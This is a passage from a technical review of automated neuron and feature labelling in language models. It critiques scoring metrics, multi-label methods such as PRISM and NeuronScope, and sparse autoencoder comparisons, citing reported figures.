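Oikarinen and colleagues tested the 18 scores in a similar way, on real neurons from vision and language models. For each neuron, they took the best-matching concept and a list of the inputs that contained it. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of that list, as if the label covered only some of the right inputs. In the extra labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, as if the label were too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues connect the missing labels test with polysemantic neurons, where a label may name only one of several concepts.

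| Score | Neurons whose score fell, missing labels | Neurons whose score fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Only five scores passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many of the others failed because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept. Plain accuracy, for instance, is near 100% for almost any label of a neuron that fires once in a thousand inputs.

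Recall's good result on missing labels calls for caution, because researchers often measure recall by showing people a neuron's strongest inputs and asking whether the label fits. Random deletion removes some of those inputs from the list, so the score falls. But a real second concept may appear only among weaker activations, in which case leaving it out of the label would not affect the score.

A score that passes this test may still not be enough to identify an incomplete label in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues counted any fall of more than 0.001 from the score of their best label as a pass. Someone who scores a single label for a real neuron has no complete label to compare it with. A correlation of 0.70 could mean that the label misses half of the neuron's firings, or that the label is complete and the simulator makes mistakes.

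Researchers now often combine scores. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) can rank explanations by seven scores, including F1 for detection and for fuzzing. When comparing their labels with those of earlier methods, Liu and colleagues still used correlation with the neuron's activations. More scores won't reveal a second concept if they all use the same test inputs. F1 also depends on the mixture of inputs. On equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, the half-label has an F1 of 0.67 and the vague label 0.96. On random text, where the vague label is usually wrong when it predicts activation, its F1 drops to 0.33 while the half-label's stays at 0.67.

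### Which inputs would expose the missing half?

The simplest remedy is to draw test inputs at random from everything that makes the neuron fire, including inputs that activate it only weakly, and to read the ones the label doesn't cover. In a sample of 50 inputs for the neuron in the example, about 25 would be about winter sports. An average score doesn't show that these 25 failures share a topic, but a person or an agent who read them would see it immediately. Even if winter sports accounted for only a tenth of the firings, the sample would include about five inputs on the topic.

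Reporting accuracy separately for each level of activation also helps. If road transport produced the stronger half of the activations and winter sports the weaker half, detection would be perfect on the five strongest groups of texts and fail completely on the five weakest, a difference that the overall accuracy of 0.75 doesn't show.

Sampling at random from all inputs is unbiased but wasteful, because only three or four of 180 inputs would activate the neuron. There is also a 16% chance that none of the 180 would be about winter sports. *Beyond Top Activations* proposes importance sampling, in which testers pick informative inputs more often and give them less weight in the score to correct for this. With 180 inputs per neuron and three people rating each input, the paper projected a cost of about $2.20 per label and an error of 20–25% in the estimated correlation. That error is nearly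 as large as the half-label's drop from 1 to 0.70, so one neuron's score would still be weak evidence, though averages over many neurons would be more reliable.

Measuring precision requires other inputs, chosen because the label covers or nearly covers them. Huang and colleagues' audit used both kinds of input. Labels that had scored highly on OpenAI's test got an F1, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.56.

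## Can agents describe several concepts per neuron?

An agent that has found both road transport and winter sports can report both only if it may return a list. With both labels, a perfect simulator would predict the neuron exactly. But adding wrong labels can lower the score. Suppose the agent adds three concepts that the neuron doesn't respond to, each covering another 1% of text. The list then covers 5% of text while the neuron fires on only 2%, and the correlation on random text falls to 0.62, below the 0.70 that "road transport" scores alone. Detection accuracy would fall only to 0.98. A method that returns several labels therefore has to determine how many to include.

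### One label for each pole

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fix the number of labels in advance at two per neuron, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. Their team at the research organisation Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, collecting separate example passages for each neuron's most positive and most negative activations. The two sets are often related. One neuron's most negative activations are on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones include "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra". A method that looked only at positive activations would miss the passages about the Pacific Northwest.

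Within each pole, the method still returns a single label. A language model reads 10 to 20 exemplars and proposes 25 labels, a simulator uses each label to predict the neuron's activations, and the method keeps the label that gives the best predictions. In an example with five candidates, "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08 and a label listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Keeping only the best label makes sense when the candidates are competing explanations of the same activations, but if two candidates each correctly described a different concept, the method would discard one of them.

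The winning labels for 100 random neurons had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activations, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's labels. The whole project cost about five cents per neuron. But the test texts were mostly each neuron's strongest activations, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they want to explain depends on weaker ones. They also mention "bible" neurons that are active on examples unrelated to the Bible, and suggest superposition as a possible cause.

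### Five labels from PRISM

The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* always gives a neuron five labels. It ranks text by the neuron's average activation and samples 1,000 passages at even steps through the top 1%, which gives more variety than taking the 1,000 strongest. A sentence encoder converts each passage into a list of numbers, placing passages with similar content close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the passages into five groups. It starts with five centres, then repeatedly assigns each passage to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its passages. Finally, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 passages in each group that activate the neuron most, with the most activating words in brackets, and writes one label per group.

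The encoder has no information about which words activated the neuron, so a neuron for "Tuesday" could produce one group of passages about sport and another about business. The labels should still agree, because Gemini's input marks the activating word in brackets. The researchers use this agreement to measure polysemanticity. They run the five labels through the encoder and average the similarity of all ten pairs. A low average suggests that the neuron represents several concepts rather than one.

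One of the researchers checked this by hand on six neurons, labelling the groups without seeing Gemini's labels. For one neuron, Gemini mentioned units of time in almost every label and the researcher wrote "time measurements". For another, both found a wide mixture but disagreed about some of its contents. The researcher listed "encryption" and "separation", while Gemini listed "recollection" and "personal experiences". The researcher also rated how mixed each neuron was, and these ratings correlated closely with the automatic scores, though the test was small.

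The researchers score each label by whether texts written to fit it activate the neuron more than unrelated texts do. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They report the best score among the five labels and the average score.

| Labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from random sentences, GPT-2 XL | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.65 | 0.52 |
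| PRISM, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 |

PRISM scores 0.85 on GPT-2 XL neurons when only the best of its labels for each neuron counts. Five labels taken from the wrong neurons score 0.65 under the same rule. That is a fairer baseline than OpenAI's single labels, which score 0.64 on the same neurons. PRISM still scores higher, which means that at least one of its labels usually describes something the neuron responds to.

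If a neuron had five concepts and PRISM had found them all, every label should score well and the average should be close to the best score. Suppose each label either works perfectly, scoring 1, or is useless, scoring 0.5. An average of 0.65 would then mean that 1.5 of the five labels work. For Llama, 0.52 would mean that one label in 25 works. The real figures are probably higher, because this test underrates neurons that respond to single words. Even so, most of the evidence for PRISM's advantage comes from one good label per neuron. Neither column measures whether the five labels together cover what makes the neuron fire.

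When the researchers instead used passages from the top quarter of the activation range, the best label again scored 0.85. With passages from the bottom quarter, it scored 0.69, about the same as labels written from random sentences. PRISM is therefore unlikely to find a second concept that produces only weak activations.

### NeuronScope's four agents

PRISM groups passages and then writes labels. NeuronScope, the system that Liu and colleagues built, writes explanations first and groups those. It divides the work among four agents:

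- The hypothesis agent reads strongly activating passages and writes several broad explanations, keeping every plausible clue.
- The decomposition agent splits the explanations into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'."
- The clustering agent groups sentences with similar meanings and keeps the most central sentence from each group.
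- The refinement agent rewrites each of those sentences for up to five rounds. In each round it proposes eight versions, and a simulator scores how well each one predicts the neuron's activations.

GPT-4o does the writing, and an algorithm called HDBSCAN groups sentences that lie close together. HDBSCAN determines the number of groups automatically, and each group has at least two sentences.

In one example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the hypothesis agent first proposed an explanation about calculation, in particular words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". Its second explanation was about the start of lines of code or comments, and its third was about faulty or unfinished code. The decomposition agent turned these into 16 sentences, and the clustering agent reduced them to six, which became the final labels. None of the six mentions calculation, so the system lost one of its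 own hypotheses. It also counted another more than once, because three of the labels concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, and "#" starts a comment in Python.

The scores in the table are correlations between simulated and real activations, averaged over the four layers that Liu and colleagues tested in each model.

| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
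|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Refinement raises the score by about 0.05 in every Llama layer and by 0.10 in every Qwen layer. Some of that gain may come from selection. The refinement agent can try 40 versions of a label and keep the one that scores best on a set of texts, and Liu and colleagues appear to report scores on the same kind of set. Choi and colleagues, who chose the best of 25 labels, found that scores on fresh texts differed by 0.04 on average and were often slightly lower. A difference of that size would account for most of the gain in Llama but less than half in Qwen.

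The scores also don't show that several labels are better than one, because the main baseline, NeuronScope without its refinement agent, already writes several labels per neuron. Liu and colleagues also print NeuronScope's descriptions of five neurons beside descriptions generated with Choi and colleagues' approach, marking the different meanings in colour, but they give no scores for this comparison. NeuronScope's lists are visibly more specific, but the comparison doesn't show whether they predict the neurons better.

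Scoring each label separately would penalize a good list. If a neuron has five equally common concepts, all rare in text, a perfect label for one of them correlates with the neuron's activations at only about 0.45, compared with 0.70 for a neuron with two. Llama's lower scores could therefore come from its longer lists rather than worse labels. Giving the simulator the whole list at once would be better, because a complete list could then score 1 however many concepts it contained, and false entries would lower the score.

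### Does Llama really have twice as many concepts?

NeuronScope's concept counts differ much more between models than between layers. All four Llama layers average between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts per neuron, while every layer in Gemma and Qwen averages between 2.2 and 2.5. Such a consistent gap might reflect a real difference between the networks. PRISM's results offer some support, since its labels for a single Llama neuron are almost as dissimilar as labels drawn at random from different neurons. But those labels are barely better than chance at predicting activations, so their variety may come from bad labelling.

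The clustering is another reason for doubt, because Liu and colleagues count groups of sentences that GPT-4o wrote, and the number of groups depends partly on how GPT-4o phrases things. Neuron 6064 in layer 10 of Llama gets three labels, for "traits", "common" and shared features in general. The baseline covers all three with a single description, words that identify what the members of a group have in common. Neuron 10873 in layer 5 responds to names such as "RealEstate" and "homedepot". Its three labels concern web branding, blended brand names and words joined in the style of programming code, and "words run together" would cover most of that. A person might count one concept in each neuron where NeuronScope counts three.

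By default, HDBSCAN never returns exactly one group. If Liu and colleagues kept that setting, an average of 2.3 is close to the lowest the system can produce, and many of Qwen's neurons could have a single concept. They also analysed only the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often. Those neurons may well have more uses than average, so neither count can represent the whole layer.

One check would be to shuffle the exemplars among neurons in the same model and run the system again. If it still found five concepts per neuron in Llama and two in Qwen, the counts would depend little on the individual neurons. Another check would be to run it on planted functions with one, two and five concepts, where the testers know the right answer.

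### Comparing the groups with chance

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) build a comparison with chance into their measure of polysemanticity. They study channels in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A channel is one neuron that the network applies at every position in the image. For each channel, they cut out the 50 image patches that activate it most, use CLIP to convert the patches to lists of numbers, and use k-means to divide them into two to five groups.

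They choose the number of groups with the silhouette score. For one patch, let *a* be its average distance to the other patches in its group and *b* its average distance to the patches in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the silhouette is 0.75, and the patch clearly belongs to its group. If *a* and *b* are equal, the silhouette is 0. Gupta and Kumar choose the number of groups that gives the highest average silhouette.

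Their index combines that average with two other measurements. One is how closely the groups match the categories of the original photographs. The other is how clearly each group has a name, which they measure as the gap between the CLIP scores of its two best-fitting phrases. For each measurement, they generate 20 randomised versions of the data, calculate how many standard deviations the real value lies above the random average, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A chance result becomes 0.5, and one two standard deviations above chance becomes 0.88. They then multiply the three numbers, so a channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125, and one two standard deviations above chance on all three has an index of 0.68.

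In ResNet-50's last block, the index separates real channels from randomised data with a score of 0.987, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Channels in that block have higher index values than those in the block before it, and the patches for most of the high-scoring channels fall into two or three groups. In channel 1680, 54% of the patches show column-like structures and 46% show foliage and similar backgrounds.

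However, the randomisation for the silhouette score is flawed because Gupta and Kumar rotate all of the points together, which leaves every distance unchanged. The silhouette depends only on distances, so the rotated points would have the same score as the originals. The perfect separation they report on this measurement is therefore hard to reconcile with the method as they describe it. A suitable comparison would destroy the clusters, for example by drawing points from a single cloud with the same overall spread.

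The method also can't conclude that a channel has one concept, because its search starts at two groups. It relies on single-concept channels having a low index. But the naming measurement doesn't compare the groups with each other, so two groups that CLIP clearly recognises as dogs would score well. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gives a ranking that correlates only 0.42 with the original, and changing CLIP's text model gives naming scores that correlate only 0.21 with the originals.

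Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the groups matter to the network by pasting patches into images that strongly activate a channel. In ten high-scoring channels, a patch from the same group raised the activation slightly, while a patch from the channel's other group lowered it. The drop is surprising because patches from both groups strongly activate the channel. Perhaps a patch of foliage no longer raises the activation when it sits among columns, so the channel's response to each concept depends on the surroundings.

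Researchers therefore can't use the index to choose between five concepts in Llama and two in Qwen, and Gupta and Kumar did not apply it to language models. Their basic idea would still help, because a count of concepts means little until researchers know what count the same procedure gives on data with no separate concepts.

### Modes from circuits

Tigges and colleagues, in the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, define a neuron's modes by what it does in the network. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many groups of neurons called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, and these connections form a small circuit. They then group similar circuits, and each group is a mode.

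Grouping passages by the neuron's role in the computation can raise or lower the number of modes. Two passages on unrelated topics belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Passages on similar topics could belong to different modes if different neurons drive this neuron's activation or use its output. Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts as secondary, because whether two things count as one concept can depend on how well the researcher understands the computation.

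They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. The rest have only a few modes that matter. They weight modes by effect because a simple count would make the Colorado neuron, which has a rare second mode for tornadoes, look as mixed as a neuron that divides its activity equally between two concepts. Weighting shows that Colorado dominates, but it also makes the tornado mode easy to ignore.

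| Work | What the researchers group | Number per neuron the method allows | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | nothing; they label each pole | two | two labels |
| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | passages with similar content | five | five labels, some nearly identical |
| Liu and colleagues | sentences from GPT-4o's explanations | HDBSCAN decides | about five in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.3 in Qwen3-4B |
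| Gupta and Kumar | image patches | two to five | two or three in high-scoring channels |
| Tigges and colleagues | circuits around the neuron | one or more | one mode, or one that dominates |

Methods that return a fixed or limited number can show only indirectly that a neuron has one concept, through similar labels or a low index. The circuit method can show this directly, so its result is more informative. But it still involves clustering, so its counts also depend on how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes.

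Tigges and colleagues' claims about short descriptions are also narrower in scope, covering only strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. That range is much wider than the 10 to 20 exemplars that Choi and colleagues' labels are based on, but it leaves out the weak activations that made many of Pythia's neurons look so mixed.

### How demanding are the tests?

In Tigges and colleagues' study, agents run experiments on a neuron and write a description, which other models then use in three tests.

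The easiest test is detection, in which a judge model is right 95% of the time when the alternatives are random text. Suppose half of the passages activate the neuron. A description would score 95% if it missed a tenth of those passages and made no other mistakes, or if it covered all of them but also matched a tenth of the random ones. Missing the tornado mode would lower the score very little, and "places in the American West" would do nearly as well as "Colorado" unless the test included passages about Utah or Wyoming.

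Simulation is more demanding. The researchers switch the neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then measure how much of the damage the simulated activations repair. They simulate only the strong activations, and report that these repair 73% of the most that any simulation could. If switching off a neuron raised the model's error by 10 units and at most 8 were repairable, the simulated activations would repair about 5.8.

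A vague description would score badly because it would produce activations in the wrong places, which might cause new damage. Unlike correlation, the test also gives most weight to the activations that matter most to the model. But a missing mode lowers the score only by its share of the damage. If Colorado accounted for 99% of the repairable damage, a description that omitted tornadoes could still repair 99%. If a neuron had two modes with shares of 75% and 25%, a nearly perfect description of the first alone would repair about 73%. An average of 73% is therefore good evidence that the descriptions capture most of what neurons do, but weak evidence that they list every mode.

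For the third test, an agent uses the description to write text that activates the neuron. The agents wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token corpus. A description based on a coincidence in the exemplars would be unlikely to help an agent do this. But a description can pass by covering only one mode, since an agent could write a strongly activating passage about Colorado without knowing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. As with FIND's two-concept functions, scoring each mode separately would reveal the omission.

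### Does the result hold for other models?

Tigges and colleagues argue, in part, that a model needs few of its neurons at a time. They removed the weakest 92% of activations by keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. They left the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token, unchanged. inneratom-ai's study of 23 open models measured how many neurons each model needed to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%, the same rise as in Goodfire's test. Six of the models were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron.

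Counting the shared expert, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in Goodfire's model, or 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together. Dense models need a larger share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rises about sixfold across the Qwen3 models and 1.4-fold across the Granite models.

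Even with a perfect list of modes for every neuron, a researcher explaining one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would face hundreds of thousands of active neurons. Dense models also rely on a larger share of their activations, so describing only the strongest ones may leave out more of what matters.

The router may also make neurons look more selective. An expert's neurons seem unusually selective when researchers look only at the tokens the router sends them. But when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. If sorting also affects modes, a neuron that would respond to two concepts might receive tokens from only one of them. The study did not count modes or test labels, and inneratom-ai has not run the k-means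 check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

The objection testingthewaters raised to Goodfire's choice of texts applies to every method that derives modes from a sample. Besides jailbreaks and gibberish, testingthewaters proposes trying system prompts, other documents that developers emphasise late in training, and "glitch tokens", rare tokens that make models behave strangely. Concentrating on strong activations would not help, because a mode that appears only in such material might be very strong yet absent from the sample.

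testingthewaters also suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. By that standard, learning that the Colorado neuron fires on a passage about Colorado adds little. Its tornado mode would be more informative, since nobody reading a weather report would expect a neuron for Colorado to be involved.

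## Are sparse-autoencoder features easier to label than neurons?

An agent that labels a mixed neuron has to find the neuron's concepts one by one, and has no way to confirm that it has found them all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate the concepts first, giving each its own feature. Early comparisons favoured SAE features over neurons by a wide margin. Work from 2026 has narrowed that margin, though SAE features still lead in some cases.

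### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE rewrites a layer's activations, a list of numbers x, in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, which gives an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here f is the list of feature activations, E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are lists of learned constants. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible:

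loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. Every direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Researchers choose λ and the dictionary size. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that this trade-off is smooth, with no obvious best setting, and took this as weak evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

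With more features than neurons, many combinations of features can produce the same activations. The sparsity penalty steers the SAE towards combinations with little total activation, which usually means few active features. If the network represents concepts as directions and uses only a few at a time, the SAE has a good chance of finding those directions. If either assumption is false, there is no particular reason for its features to match the network's.

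### A bus, a skier and an oven

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, but represents three concepts. "Bus" gives the activations (10, 0), "skiing" gives (6, 8) and "oven" gives (0, 10). Neuron A responds to both "bus" and "skiing", but an agent that looked only at its strongest activations would label it "road transport".

Now suppose an SAE has learned three directions: (1, 0) for road transport, (0.6, 0.8) for winter sports and (0, 1) for cooking. It can reproduce the activations for "skiing" exactly in two ways. One is winter sports at 10, and the other is road transport at 6 plus cooking at 8. The total activation is 10 in the first case and 14 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. This encoder produces it:

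road transport = ReLU(A − 0.75B)

winter sports = ReLU(2.5A + 2.5B − 25)

cooking = ReLU(B − 1.33A)

| Word | Neuron A | Neuron B | Road transport | Winter sports | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| skiing | 6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| oven | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The SAE has divided neuron A's firings between two features. Each feature has its own exemplars and fits a single phrase. With only two features in the dictionary, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE could still have reproduced all three words, but its features would have been the original neurons.

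The encoder is less accurate outside these cases. A text about a bus and skiing gives (16, 8), which gives the winter sports feature a value of 35 instead of 10. A passing mention of skiing that gives (3, 4) doesn't activate the feature.

Bricken and colleagues tried training networks to have clean neurons in the first place, in some cases letting only one neuron be active at a time, but still got mixed neurons. They explain that a mixed neuron can give better predictions, using an example with four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two words,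 and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

### The case as researchers first made it

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. GPT-4 wrote each label from five strongly activating pieces of text, and the researchers scored the labels by simulation with top-and-random sampling. With 150 features from each method, SAE features scored higher on average than random directions, the residual stream's own coordinates and directions found by two standard statistical methods. The lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 the better statistical method scored about as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE offered almost no improvement.

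Many of the labels were still poor. Labels for the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly below the zero expected of a useless label.

This main comparison is also weak evidence about neurons, because the residual stream's coordinates are not hidden units. Cunningham and colleagues found those coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions. They reported mixed success with SAEs trained on hidden neurons. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to label, which would leave fewer usable features than neurons.

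Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features with the hidden neurons of a one-layer language model. They trained the SAE on eight billion sets of activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from 11 equal intervals across the range of activations and scored each interval out of 14. The score reflected how confident and specific his explanation was, and whether it fitted both the examples and the words that the feature or neuron made more likely.

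Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. Cammarata later recalled that the median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

In automatic tests, too, Claude's labels predicted feature activations better than neuron activations. Claude also used the labels to judge which words a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude had written the labels from the inputs alone, so the features' labels also helped predict their effects on the output.

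One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises to 98% at activations above 5 and falls to 25% when the feature is barely active. No neuron is similarly specific to Arabic script, which appears only once in total across the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons. The neuron whose activations most closely track the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so an agent that labelled every neuron would probably never mention Arabic.

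The result was striking but came from a very small model. Sampling from the whole activation range also makes neurons look worse than sampling only their strongest activations would, and researchers now disagree about how much the weak activations matter. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, extends the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. In automated ratings of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, the features again scored higher, with activations that were both more interpretable and more specific. In vision, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and revealed detectors for curves that no single neuron seemed to cover.

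### Labels for neurons made artificially sparse

Neurons in most current language models are rarely exactly zero, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so a test of whether something is active suits features better. To make the comparison fairer, Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 or 256 most active neurons on a token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each label from 40 short texts and then took the fuzzing and detection tests. The table gives median accuracy; guessing would give 0.5.

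| What Llama 70B labelled | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 256 most active neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on a layer of neurons | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
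| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 most active neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Labels assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Making the neurons sparser helped slightly, but they stayed far behind. Labels for Llama's neurons did hardly better than random labels.

The choice of labeller mattered much less. Labels for SAE features had a median fuzzing score of 0.70 when written by Llama 8B, 0.76 by Llama 70B, and 0.75 by either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or people. Switching the labeller from Llama 8B to Llama 70B thus raised the score by 0.06, while switching from neurons to features raised it by 0.14 for Gemma and at least 0.24 for Llama. These results suggest that what an agent has to label matters more than how capable the agent is, although these labellers date from 2024 and ran no experiments.

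The test may still have disadvantaged neurons, because its examples included weak activations and a single label for both poles would often have to describe two different things.

### Does experimenting beat labelling in one pass?

SAE features can still be polysemantic, and a label written from their exemplars can be wrong in the same ways as a neuron's. SAGE, an agent introduced by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), checks its labels by experiment. It consists of several copies of GPT-5 with different roles. It starts from the ten texts that activate a feature most and writes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. It writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, measures the feature's activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another sentence. Before finishing, it reviews the evidence and can ask for more tests. If it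 has accepted several hypotheses that don't overlap, the final description includes them all.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the one-pass method of Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, using GPT-5 and the same exemplars for both. They tested ten random features in each of four layers of three models. (The features for Qwen3-4B came from a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE.) Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that bring the feature to at least half of its highest activation among the exemplars. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real activations on texts that the labeller had not seen. These are averages over the four layers:

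| Model | Generative, one pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE roughly doubles generative accuracy but improves predictive accuracy much less, and hardly at all for Qwen. One would expect this if experiments mainly correct labels that are too broad. The one-pass label for one Qwen feature covered English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a Gemma feature about locks in computer code, SAGE tested a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door, and the feature did not activate.

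A narrower label scores well on generated sentences even if it misses a second concept, so the large gain is not evidence that SAGE finds everything a feature responds to. SAGE also writes sentences to activate the feature as part of its labelling process, and generative accuracy measures how well such sentences work. Some of SAGE's gain may come from having more attempts, so a stronger baseline would have let the one-pass method write several labels and keep the best. When Han and colleagues varied the number of starting hypotheses, predictive accuracy rose only from 0.648 with five to 0.667 with fifteen.

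The experiments can nevertheless reveal features that are still mixed. For one feature in an early layer of Qwen, SAGE ruled out "Amsterdam" and "hamster" but returned "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These four words share a few letters but no meaning, so a single label based on meaning would fail here, as it does for a polysemantic neuron.

Some features can't be described simply by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it follow no obvious pattern. More generally, features with poor input labels tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces an agent, DAFI, that describes both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effects on the output. It records successful revisions and uses the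 lessons on later features. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* first chooses which features to investigate, then refines their explanations.

### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues found evidence that tracing a behaviour does not require far more neurons than SAE features, although it should if neurons were as polysemantic as the early comparisons suggested. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons or features by their estimated influence on that preference, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations.

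A circuit's faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference the circuit preserves. Suppose the full model favours "are" by 4 units, the circuit favours it by 3.6, and a model with everything set to its average favours it by 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging out only the circuit to check that the preference disappeared. They chose the circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs.

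About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect results on both tests. Earlier work had made neuron circuits look larger than SAE circuits.

First, earlier comparisons often used a layer's outputs in place of its neurons. A layer in this model has 14,336 neurons, and a table of weights turns their activations into 4,096 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum over all the neurons, so it would mix concepts even if every neuron responded to only one. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. Nothing similar acts on the outputs. Using the activations instead of the outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

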